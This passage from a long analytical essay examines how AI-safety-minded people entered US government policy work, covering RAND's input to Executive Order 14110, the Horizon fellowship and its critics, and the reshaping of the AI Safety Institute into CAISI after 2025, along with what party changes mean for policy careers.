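Similar proposals could have come from others, including Muehlhauser, who in April had published a list that overlapped with Alstott's, and Buchanan, who was working on AI policy inside the White House. But Politico reported, in a passage quoted in Cruz's letter, that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, on AI safety and security. According to the letter, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, and a RAND spokesperson later described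 it as initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025, RAND told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in writing the order, though its researchers had given technical input.

RAND helped according to all these accounts, but they differ on how much. Cruz's letter is unreliable on the motive, since it also presents the order as part of a campaign to censor Americans and wrongly describes Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of AI companies. But the overlap of roles it describes is real. Matheny was one of five members of a trust that helps oversee Anthropic, and he sat on the board of the organisation behind the Horizon fellowship, while RAND advised on rules that would apply to Anthropic.

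RAND's part was also only one part of the order. The opening section of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists fraud, discrimination, lost jobs and weaker competition among the dangers of AI, as well as risks to national security. An earlier White House document on people's rights, led by Alondra Nelson's team at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, influenced much of the rest of the order. Buchanan told CSIS that the order made parts of that document's broader vision more concrete.

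Still, the safety provisions are better evidence than the chip controls that concern about dangerous AI affected policy. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that one of the government's core purposes is to deal with rare disasters that nobody else has a reason to prevent, such as bioterrorism and cyberattacks. The safety test results were meant to help the government do this. The burden on companies was small. One chief executive estimated that compliance would take one employee about a day a year.

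Alstott's influence on the order also shows that people could help write policy without being in office. He had left the White House, but he knew the subject, had a specific proposal and had recently worked with the people drafting the order. The patient strategy was right about career capital in his case, since it stayed useful after he left the job where he built it.

The order also created openings for less experienced people. Buchanan estimated that the administration hired more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to build AI expertise across federal agencies. Few readers of the 2019 advice could have competed with Matheny or Chhabra for a post in 2021, but by 2023 some were qualified for these jobs.

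## Fellowships in Congress and the agencies by 2023

By 2022, a new policy fellowship offered newcomers a quicker way into government than years of preparation. Open Philanthropy launched it in 2021, and the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service now runs it as the Horizon Fellowship. On its first timetable, the fellowship could place a scientist with no government experience in a senator's office about five months after the application deadline.

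Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, had earlier helped to launch CSET and recruit its staff. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), that he had met many people who knew the technology well but were risky to hire because they had never worked in policy. It was often easier, he said, to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. A fellowship removes most of the employer's risk because somebody else selects, trains and pays the newcomer.

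### How the fellowship works

Applicants need some expertise in AI, biotechnology or a related technology, but no policy experience. For the first round, which closed on 15 September 2021, Open Philanthropy asked for a CV and several short essays, and preferred people with a graduate degree and several years of work experience. Recent graduates could apply only for junior posts at think tanks. Horizon now also uses interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, according to its latest announcement, which Binghamton University reposted as *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

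Most of those selected train part-time while they keep their jobs or finish their degrees. They learn how the government works and practise writing for policymakers. According to Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the second cohort's part-time training took ten weeks at roughly seven to ten hours a week, mostly online, and ended with a weekend in Washington. People going to Congress instead had three weeks of full-time, paid training in Washington.

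Finalists then look for a host office, and the programme gives them introductions and interview practice. In the early rounds, candidates for agencies and think tanks had two months to find a host, and candidates for Congress had three weeks. Anyone who failed had to leave the programme. All 15 finalists in the first round found one, which isn't surprising, since the host gets a trained specialist without paying a salary. Open Philanthropy had noted that 100 congressional offices wanted one of the 30 AAAS fellows in 2019, and that TechCongress received seven offers for each of its fellows in 2020.

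Fellows work full-time under the host's direction while the programme pays them. The first term lasts a year, or six months for junior fellows, and fellows may get a second. A fellow can spend one year at a think tank and the next in Congress. In 2023 the standard stipend was $105,000 a year, or $70,000 for junior fellows, plus $15,000 for health care. Zwetsloot wanted the pay to be high enough not to put people off, but not so high that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

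### From 15 fellows to more than 100

Open Philanthropy funded the first cohort with a grant of $2,869,940, or about $191,000 per fellow, though some of the money went to host organisations and running costs. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* dates the grant to January 2022.

Ten of the 15 fellows on Open Philanthropy's list worked on AI and five on biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological weapons). Across both fields, ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. Only three of the AI fellows started in government, two in the Senate and one at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

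Horizon then became a separate nonprofit and spent $2.66 million in its first year. By January 2026 it had placed more than 80 fellows and was training another 35, according to a Horizon Institute for Public Service job advert, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). The older TechCongress programme, which places people only in Congress, had 15 fellows in its 2026 cohort (TechCongress, *Where They're Serving*). Horizon had also started a part-time programme with mentoring and grants of up to $100,000 for people trying to enter AI policy. It said a shortage of its own staff was the main limit on further growth.

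### Where the fellows were in autumn 2023

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, from October 2023, is the fullest public account of the fellows' positions. Its reporter asked each congressional office what its fellow did.

| Office | Fellow's field | What the office said |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Martin Heinrich, Democrat | AI | The fellow always works under senior aides |
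| Senator Mike Rounds, Republican | AI | No reply |
| Senator Todd Young, Republican | Biosecurity | The fellow has "limited involvement in AI policymaking" |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal, Democrat | AI | Would not say whether the fellow, who came from OpenAI, was working on Blumenthal's plan to license AI companies |
| House Science Committee | AI | The fellow works under policy staff on the committee's priorities |
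| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | The fellow worked mostly on a law about chips and science, and the committee then hired the fellow full-time |

Politico also found current and former AI fellows at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at think tanks including RAND and CSET.

Heinrich, Rounds and Young were Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, so this was remarkable access for a programme in its second year. But Politico could say that all three had a Horizon fellow only by counting biosecurity as closely related to AI. The two subjects overlap, since AI might help someone design a biological weapon. Young's fellow, though, mostly helped him with his work on a national commission on biotechnology.

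The fellows' effect is much harder to judge. Photographs show at least two of them, from the offices of Heinrich and Rounds, at Schumer's closed forum for senators and company heads that September. The forums did not lead to a comprehensive law, so anything the fellows contributed there had little effect on legislation. Heinrich and Rounds each took another AI fellow from AAAS that October, so they probably could have found specialist help without Horizon.

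One of the fellows' clearest contributions was outside AI. Zwetsloot said a fellow at the Department of Health and Human Services had helped run the government's free COVID test and mask programme, working in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff.

The most specific evidence on AI concerns export controls. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* cites Horizon's own profiles of two fellows. One supported work on export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. Both received offers to stay in government.

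The Washington Examiner also points to Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for the best AI chips. Banks's office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped. Chip controls already had support in both parties, so Banks may well have introduced the bill without the fellow.

### Whether fellows stayed in policy

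A fellowship helps the patient strategy most if fellows stay in policy afterwards. Founders Pledge reported in its recommendation to donors, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, that all the fellows who had finished were still in policy and public service roles. It had interviewed several fellows and other people in the policy world, but cautioned that it was too early to judge the programme's effect on careers with any confidence.

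Horizon's own figures are a little lower, and depend on the definition:

| Date | Horizon's claim about its alumni |
|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | More than 90% moved to full-time policy and government roles; 100% if graduate programmes count |
| January 2026 | "A large majority" stay in policy and public service |
| July 2026 | Over 90% moved to full-time policy and government roles |

Both 2025 figures come from Horizon Institute for Public Service's announcement *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. Up to a tenth of the alumni had therefore gone back to university. Some of them may well return to policy, since the schools Horizon names include RAND's graduate school of public policy.

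Horizon did the counting itself, and these announcements don't include the number of alumni or how long after the fellowship it checked. The word "transitioned" suggests that it counted people's first job afterwards. If so, someone who spent six months at a think tank and then joined an AI company would still count as a success. The first cohort started in 2022, so by the summer of 2025 even its members had been out of the programme for about two years at most.

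There is also no comparison group. People apply for a policy fellowship because they are interested in policy, and many would have gone into it anyway. One of the first AI fellows had already completed an AAAS fellowship and managed a professional association's relations with Congress and federal agencies. One of the biosecurity fellows had worked on arms control at the State Department. All the fellows Founders Pledge interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, which is some evidence of an effect. Tracking the applicants whom Horizon narrowly rejected would provide better evidence.

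TechCongress reports a much lower figure, but it counts only fellows who stay in Congress, while Horizon's measure also counts those who leave for a federal agency or a think tank. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) quotes TechCongress's founder, Travis Moore, as saying that two-thirds of fellows want to stay in Congress and just under a third can, or about half of those who want to. Moore blamed tight staff budgets.

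Horizon's congressional fellows face the same budgets, so many of its alumni probably leave Congress for policy jobs elsewhere. That may be fine for their careers, but it does less for the offices they leave. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, told Bordelon that technology fellows typically leave within a year or two, so lawmakers can hardly build lasting expertise. The Senate Commerce Committee avoided this by hiring its fellow.

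### Politico's charges and the replies

Politico published its investigation about two weeks before President Biden signed the executive order on AI. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington, and quoted critics who objected to the secrecy, the conflict of interest and the focus on distant risks.

#### Hidden backers

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, said that using Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or leading AI companies. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that Horizon and Open Philanthropy were separate. Horizon's founders had worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own organisation, but Levine said that even then Open Philanthropy had played no active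 part in screening, training or placing fellows.

Open Philanthropy's grant page publicly listed the name and host of every fellow in the first cohort, along with the cost. But Open Philanthropy was more involved than Levine's answer suggests. In 2021 it planned to pay some fellows directly, and fellowships could be renewed only with its agreement.

Horizon's later funding was harder to trace. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner reported that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon had other donors, but that grant was more than four times what it spent in its first year, so it probably still depended heavily on the couple behind Open Philanthropy.

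Politico found a clearer example of discretion at RAND. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott emailed several people a proposal for licensing advanced AI, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained the request by saying that the proposal wasn't final. Alstott was not a Horizon fellow, but the email made it easier to believe in a hidden campaign.

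#### Writing laws that the funder cares about

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests, or draft laws that might benefit the funder. Open Philanthropy had included "drafting legislation" in its description of the congressional posts. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president.

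Levine replied that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and that it was "misguided" to think money motivated the funders or grantees. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Zwetsloot said the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals or direct people to particular offices.

These replies mostly address the suspicion that someone wanted to profit. Stretton's rule also covers a funder that wants certain policies, and Open Philanthropy had said in 2021 that managing the long-term effects of AI was one of its top priorities and that government policy would shape those effects. By that standard, the fellows had a conflict of interest even if nobody made any money. But the standard is so strict that it would rule out many fellowships on specific subjects, because few donors will pay for specialists in a subject they don't care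 about.

The critics' main example was licensing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, warned that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, which would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would instead burden those companies and spare smaller ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked Congress for licences, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". A fellow who helped write a licensing bill would therefore have been going against Clark's stated view, even though the bill supposedly favoured his company.

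#### Choosing people who share the funder's worries

Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Politico found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, which said the programme would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. By October 2023, the wording about shared interests was no longer on Horizon's fellowship page.

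Open Philanthropy was more direct in the first announcement, in 2021. It said it would look for "sufficient alignment" with its longtermist interests, meaning its concern for how today's choices affect the distant future, as well as fitness for policy work and relevant expertise. This was a looser test than the critics suspected, since a person can be interested in a risk without believing that it is large, but it was still a test, at least for the first two cohorts. The denial is more believable for Horizon after it became independent. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows' opinions varied widely, and some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

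#### Attention taken from present harms

Raji feared that talk of existential danger would distract lawmakers from harms AI was already causing, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the White House's document on people's rights and AI, said there was a feeling that "we get one shot" before Congress stopped paying attention. If that is right, the time senators spend on bioweapons leaves them less time to address discrimination.

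Levine answered that many of Open Philanthropy's grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe, and a RAND spokesperson said analysts could discuss both kinds of risk at once. Some fellows did work on present harms, including one of the first ten AI fellows, who went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on fairness in public technology.

The complaint is about the total attention available, so a few such cases don't refute it. The record of 2023 doesn't settle it, because Congress passed no broad AI law of either kind, and Biden's executive order covered both discrimination and catastrophic risks. The fellows were also only a small influence on the debate, since the heads of the leading companies were warning about extinction themselves.

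### Fellows with other funders

Two months later, Bordelon reported that AI companies were also helping to pay for congressional fellows, which made Open Philanthropy look less unusual. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35% of the money for six new AI fellows from AAAS. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had suggested the scheme and helped raise the money. AAAS said that the companies had no say in who the fellows were or where they went. Horizon had added $150,000.

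This is a more obvious conflict than the one at Horizon, because the donors were the companies that Congress was thinking of regulating. TechCongress began with money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, but by 2023 it no longer took corporate donations, and Moore called it a "red flag" when an applicant wanted to work only on AI. This approach avoids some of the suspicion Horizon faced, but it would also turn away many of the people the patient strategy was designed for.

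It was easy to confuse a worried philanthropist with a company that had products to sell. Within a week of the first investigation, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) presented the Horizon fellows as an example of "Silicon Valley forces" quietly influencing officials from the inside. According to the same article, five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times the cost of the first cohort of fellows.

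### Months to get in, at a junior rank

These fellowships required little preparation in policy, which counts against the patient strategy. Heinrich's fellow in the first cohort had a doctorate in physics and came from a job at Nvidia helping the Department of Energy use its supercomputers. An engineer who had ignored the 2019 advice and stayed in industry could start working in the Senate about as soon as someone who had followed it and taken a policy master's.

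Career capital is still useful, because the engineer's years of technical work made the fellowship possible. Mundie proposed the AAAS AI programme over dinner in July 2023, and the fellows were in Senate offices by October. AAAS could respond that fast because it had been placing scientists in Congress for 50 years, and five of the six fellows already had doctorates. People can acquire the expertise outside Washington first, provided that an organisation in Washington is ready to place them.

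Fellows start quickly, but in junior positions. They advise, draft and prepare meetings under the supervision of senior aides, and the member of Congress makes the decisions. A one-year term may also end before a bill makes progress. Horizon has since extended the programme to people with less experience and people with more. In 2025 it placed a new graduate with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, its first congressional fellow to come straight from college (Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes*). For 2027 it is adding senior fellows with 12 or more years' experience, who will lead projects, advise senior decision-makers and earn $190,000 or more a year.

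Fellows are also associated with their funder's reputation, unlike people who join an agency by the ordinary route. After October 2023, any office that took a Horizon fellow could expect questions about effective altruism and Anthropic, but offices kept taking fellows. By the Washington Examiner's count, Horizon has placed fellows with nine Republican and six Democratic offices in Congress, which is unusual because most jobs there tie a person to one party.

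Zwetsloot told Politico that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, and hoped that fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. In 2026, Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* still discussed ways to make Congress less dependent on fellows and industry briefings.

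## How a change of administration reduces what was built

A new president can make a lot of career capital lose value at once. 80,000 Hours foresaw part of this. It warned that working for one party as a political appointee can hurt a person's chances under the other, and told readers to think carefully before declaring a political allegiance. It added that they could work as nonpartisan civil servants and take a political role only if they had a chance at one of the most senior posts.

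80,000 Hours also warned that bad conduct by one official from a small community, such as effective altruism, could harm other members who wanted to work with government. Later, a person's association with a funder or former employer could cause similar trouble even when nobody had misbehaved.

Preparation has to add more to be worthwhile when the career capital it builds doesn't last. With a 5% yearly chance of running out of time, three years of preparation had to make a person 24% more productive over a 40-year career, assuming the gain was permanent. If the gain instead comes from standing in one party, and is useful only while that party holds the White House, assumed to be half the time, preparation has to add 48% in those years. At a yearly chance of 20%, the required gain is 96% if permanent and 192% if it depends on the party.

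### The AI Safety Institute after January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Officials who had spent more than a year on the order's tasks lost the instruction that gave their work priority, though not necessarily their jobs. The Commerce Department had set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and outlasted the order, though Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* calls it an offshoot of the order.

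The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left on 5 February after about a year. Insurance Journal (2025) credits her with agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. The following week, the administration left the institute's staff out of an international AI summit in Paris. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) then reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and that this would gut the institute.

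The cuts targeted probationary employees, who are easier to dismiss. Probation usually covers a person's first year or two in a job, and it can start again after a promotion. So the group included many newcomers from the Biden administration's AI hiring drive, as well as experienced officials who had just been promoted. Frazier (2025) argued in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* that the planned layoffs would weaken the government's AI expertise and probably delay Trump's own goals for AI.

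NIST dismissed 73 probationary staff on 3 March, about a seventh of the number expected. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the offices that handle chip subsidies and that none were technical staff. The people who could test AI models therefore kept their jobs, at least in that round.

Senior civil servants across the government did worse. The career Senior Executive Service (SES) shrank by 30% in a year, according to the Partnership for Public Service, so at least 30% of its members left, compared with about 11% in 2018. Job security had been much of the reason to spend two decades rising to that level. Some may have retired or resigned by choice, but the government still lost their experience.

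#### A new name and a different list of tasks

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But CAISI kept much of the institute's technical work. Its tasks, listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), included making voluntary agreements with AI developers and testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for an advocacy group, MacKenzie described these tasks as the old core mission under a new name.

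That is about right for someone who tested whether models could help build a biological weapon, but less so for someone who did international work. Under Kelly, the institute had collaborated with AI safety bodies in other countries. Under the new list, CAISI was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An official who had spent years building trust with foreign regulators would have kept those contacts but might have had to argue against the same people.

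#### Three directors in 2026

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run CAISI. Burns, the researcher whose AI safety paper appeared in the second year of his doctorate, had since worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. The department reversed its decision while he was still onboarding, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Straight Arrow News reported in *Third AI leader out in a year* that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic.

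His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over and was still filling in that November.

By then the centre had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the centre had lost staff and stopped publishing research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared this would politicise the findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more attention and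 money.

The institute survived the uncertainty of three renamings or reorganisations better than the warnings of February 2025 suggested, but a job there became less useful as career capital. A researcher whose results stay unpublished has less to show the next employer, and one who had impressed Kelly, Burns or Fall had to start again with somebody else.

### Party labels and elite degrees

People can easily become associated with a party early in their careers. The November 2025 guide from 80,000 Hours lists signals that others may notice, such as interning in a congressional office, registering with a party or joining a partisan student group. These can help with one party and hurt with the other, especially for jobs with strict vetting. Its guide to government work adds that past donations effectively lock people into one party for many roles. For instance, anyone who donated to Carrick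 Flynn's 2022 congressional campaign donated to a Democrat.

Civil servants are supposed to be protected from this because the law requires agencies to hire on merit. But 80,000 Hours notes that some analysts see elements of political vetting in the second Trump administration's hiring policies. An official with no political record may also seem partisan because of a previous employer, since many people think of the State Department as left-leaning and the Department of Homeland Security as conservative.

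Even elite degrees, which the 2019 advice valued highly, are more common among White House staff under some presidents than others. In Trump's first term, 21% of mid-level and senior White House staff had an Ivy League degree, about half the share under Biden. This doesn't prove that the degree helped applicants less under Trump, because fewer Ivy League graduates may have wanted to work for him. But a student who expects the degree to help as much under every president is probably too optimistic.

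### When a funder or employer becomes a liability

Open Philanthropy's money had helped people into the Biden White House, and later gave Republicans a reason to distrust them. Senator Ted Cruz named Dustin Moskovitz, the organization's main donor, in his 2024 letters about AI staff on loan to the government. The Washington Examiner returned to the subject in April 2026 and noted that Moskovitz had once pledged $20 million to help defeat Trump. A suspicious official could connect even a CSET researcher who had never worked for either party to a prominent opponent of the president.

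In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, into his charity to avoid appearing to have a conflict of interest. That November, Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Neither change is much help to people whose CVs already show where their funding came from.

The administration was most openly hostile to Anthropic, a company with close personal and financial ties to effective altruism. After Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". The dispute gave officials a separate reason to avoid Anthropic's former staff, so the Burns case is not good evidence that they would reject someone merely for being an effective altruist. But the distinction matters little in practice for a candidate with ties to both Anthropic and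 effective altruism.

The case also counts against 80,000 Hours' advice to work at a leading AI company first because moving into government later would be relatively easy. Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had the technical background that CAISI needed, but the government turned Burns away. Mitchell notes that another part of the government, the National Security Agency, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model at the time.

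Such hostility can fade quickly, though in this case it eased two months too late for Burns. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that by June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to the financial system had helped reopen communication between the White House and Anthropic.

### Where people went, and who stayed

Tarun Chhabra, who had led technology policy on Biden's National Security Council, became head of national security policy at Anthropic. In a September 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he praised the Trump administration's focus on adopting AI and mentioned that Anthropic had a Defense Department contract. His knowledge of chips and national security was clearly still useful. But within months Anthropic was in open conflict with the department, which probably made it harder for him to use his government experience there.

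Ben Buchanan had been on leave from Georgetown, so he had a professorship to go back to. Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott had left for RAND well before the election. They all kept their expertise and had good jobs, but they lost the power to make government decisions. Less senior people had fewer choices, particularly once many federal employees were looking for work at the same time.

The people who stayed are harder to trace. The technical staff at NIST kept their jobs through the March 2025 dismissals, and Horizon has continued to place fellows in Republican offices. 80,000 Hours lists CAISI among the employers of people who took courses from BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety and governance. CAISI got that name only in June 2025, so some of them probably worked there under Trump, though they may have joined earlier. These examples suggest that technical skill or a junior post protected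 people more than seniority did, but they are too few to show how often people with this background kept their jobs.

Contacts in the new administration didn't last long either. David Sacks, Trump's leading AI adviser, left his White House role early in 2026 for an outside advisory council, and Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June. Axios reported that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was carrying on their work. Someone who had spent 2025 winning Sacks's trust would have needed a new contact about a year later, even under the same president.

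### The advice to a federal employee in February 2025

In February 2025, a federal employee asked 80,000 Hours whether to stay in government. The employee had worked on AI policy for almost four years, was not in a leadership position, and had doubted the job's usefulness even before Trump took office. The employee was also considering spending at least four years at a company or nonprofit, or moving to the Department of Agriculture because of an interest in food.

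In 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor*, the adviser told a government employee that staying could be worth it, if possible. The adviser reasoned that US policy might be the most important means of reducing catastrophic risks from AI, that few officials understood the subject, and that this shortage of expertise might get worse. The adviser also expected the government to become gradually more stable. If the job became unbearable, the employee could try RAND, Brookings or the nonprofit Secure AI Project, though other departing officials might compete for the same jobs. The adviser was less keen on a move to the Department of Agriculture, which might be no more stable and would make less use of the employee's experience.

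The argument from scarcity is reasonable, because an expert who stays matters more when others leave. But it holds only if someone in charge wants the advice, and this employee already had doubts about that. The prediction of stability was partly right, since NIST dismissed far fewer people than feared, but its AI centre still had no permanent director in late 2026.

A better reason to stay was that leaving would have been hard to undo. An official can resign at any time, but returning means going through slow federal hiring again, with fewer entry programmes than before. After almost four years, the employee was also probably past probation, unless a recent promotion had restarted it. The advice therefore made sense for someone who could tolerate the job and was still learning from it, but less sense for someone who expected advanced AI within a few years and had a good offer elsewhere.

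### Waiting for power to change hands

Defenders of the patient strategy can reply that people regain their standing when their party returns to power. Some careers support this. Chris Fall ran the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term and came back to lead CAISI in 2026. Chhabra served under Obama, left government during Trump's first term, and returned to a senior post under Biden. According to 80,000 Hours, former White House staff often return later in more senior political roles, and many people work at organisations such as RAND while their party is out of power.

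People can do useful work while out of office. While Trump was president, Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan wrote reports at CSET working out their ideas on chip controls, and they used those ideas when Biden took over. An official with a full schedule of meetings might never have found time to write those reports.

Congress offers the quickest route back to influence. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. A Democratic aide who stayed through two years in the minority will have more experience and a much better position, because the majority chairs the committees and decides which bills come up for a vote. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Republican aides, including any fellows in Republican offices, will lose influence then.

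Trump will choose the political appointees until January 2029, so the midterms won't return former Biden officials to their old jobs. He can also veto AI bills. A former appointee could join the staff of a congressional committee, but would then question the agencies rather than run them.

How much the wait matters depends on when AI arrives. An appointee who left in January 2025 has to wait four years for the next chance to serve under a new president. If there is a 5% chance each year that it becomes too late for the work to matter, there is an 81% chance that it will still matter after four years. If the yearly chance is 20%, that falls to 41%. If the appointee's party has an even chance of winning in 2028, the chance that it wins and the work still matters is 41% at the lower yearly risk and 20% at the higher. For a congressional aide who waited two years, the chance of still having time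 was 90% at the lower risk and 64% at the higher.

So the reply is convincing for someone who expects AI to develop slowly, but much weaker otherwise. A Biden official who returns in 2029 will still have missed the decisions made in between, including the federal actions of June 2026.

### Which careers survive best

| Career | If the White House changes party | If Congress changes party |
|---|---|---|
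| Congressional staff | The job continues, but contacts in the agencies change | Committee staff gain or lose much of their influence, and some lose their jobs |
| Civil service | The job ordinarily continues under new priorities, though 2025 showed that it may not | The job continues, but the office's budget may change |
| Political appointment | The job ends | The job continues, with friendlier or more hostile oversight |
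| Think tank | The job continues, but access to officials may improve or disappear | The job continues, and different committees may want its advice |

Congressional careers are insecure, but control of Congress can change every two years, so a setback may be short. These careers suit people who are willing to choose a party and can afford to lose a job. An aide's knowledge of how to pass a bill remains useful to either party, though few aides switch sides.

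The civil service still offers the best chance of working under several presidents, despite the losses of 2025. But staying means carrying out the new president's policies. An official who helped write safety rules under Biden might spend the next four years removing them, and would have to decide whether preventing the worst mistakes was reason enough to stay.

Political appointees probably have the most influence while they are in office. If their party holds the White House half the time, an appointed post has to be more than twice as influential as a civil service post to make up for the years out of office, assuming appointees achieve nothing in those years. If they write useful proposals during that time, as the CSET group did, the appointed post can have a smaller advantage.

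Think tanks are the easiest place to keep working on AI through a change of government. New administrations recruit from think tanks that share their views, and a junior researcher sometimes follows a senior colleague into office. But a think tank researcher depends on a funder rather than on voters, and needs officials who are willing to listen. A nonpartisan institution with several donors best protects against both risks, though new presidents may look elsewhere first when filling posts.
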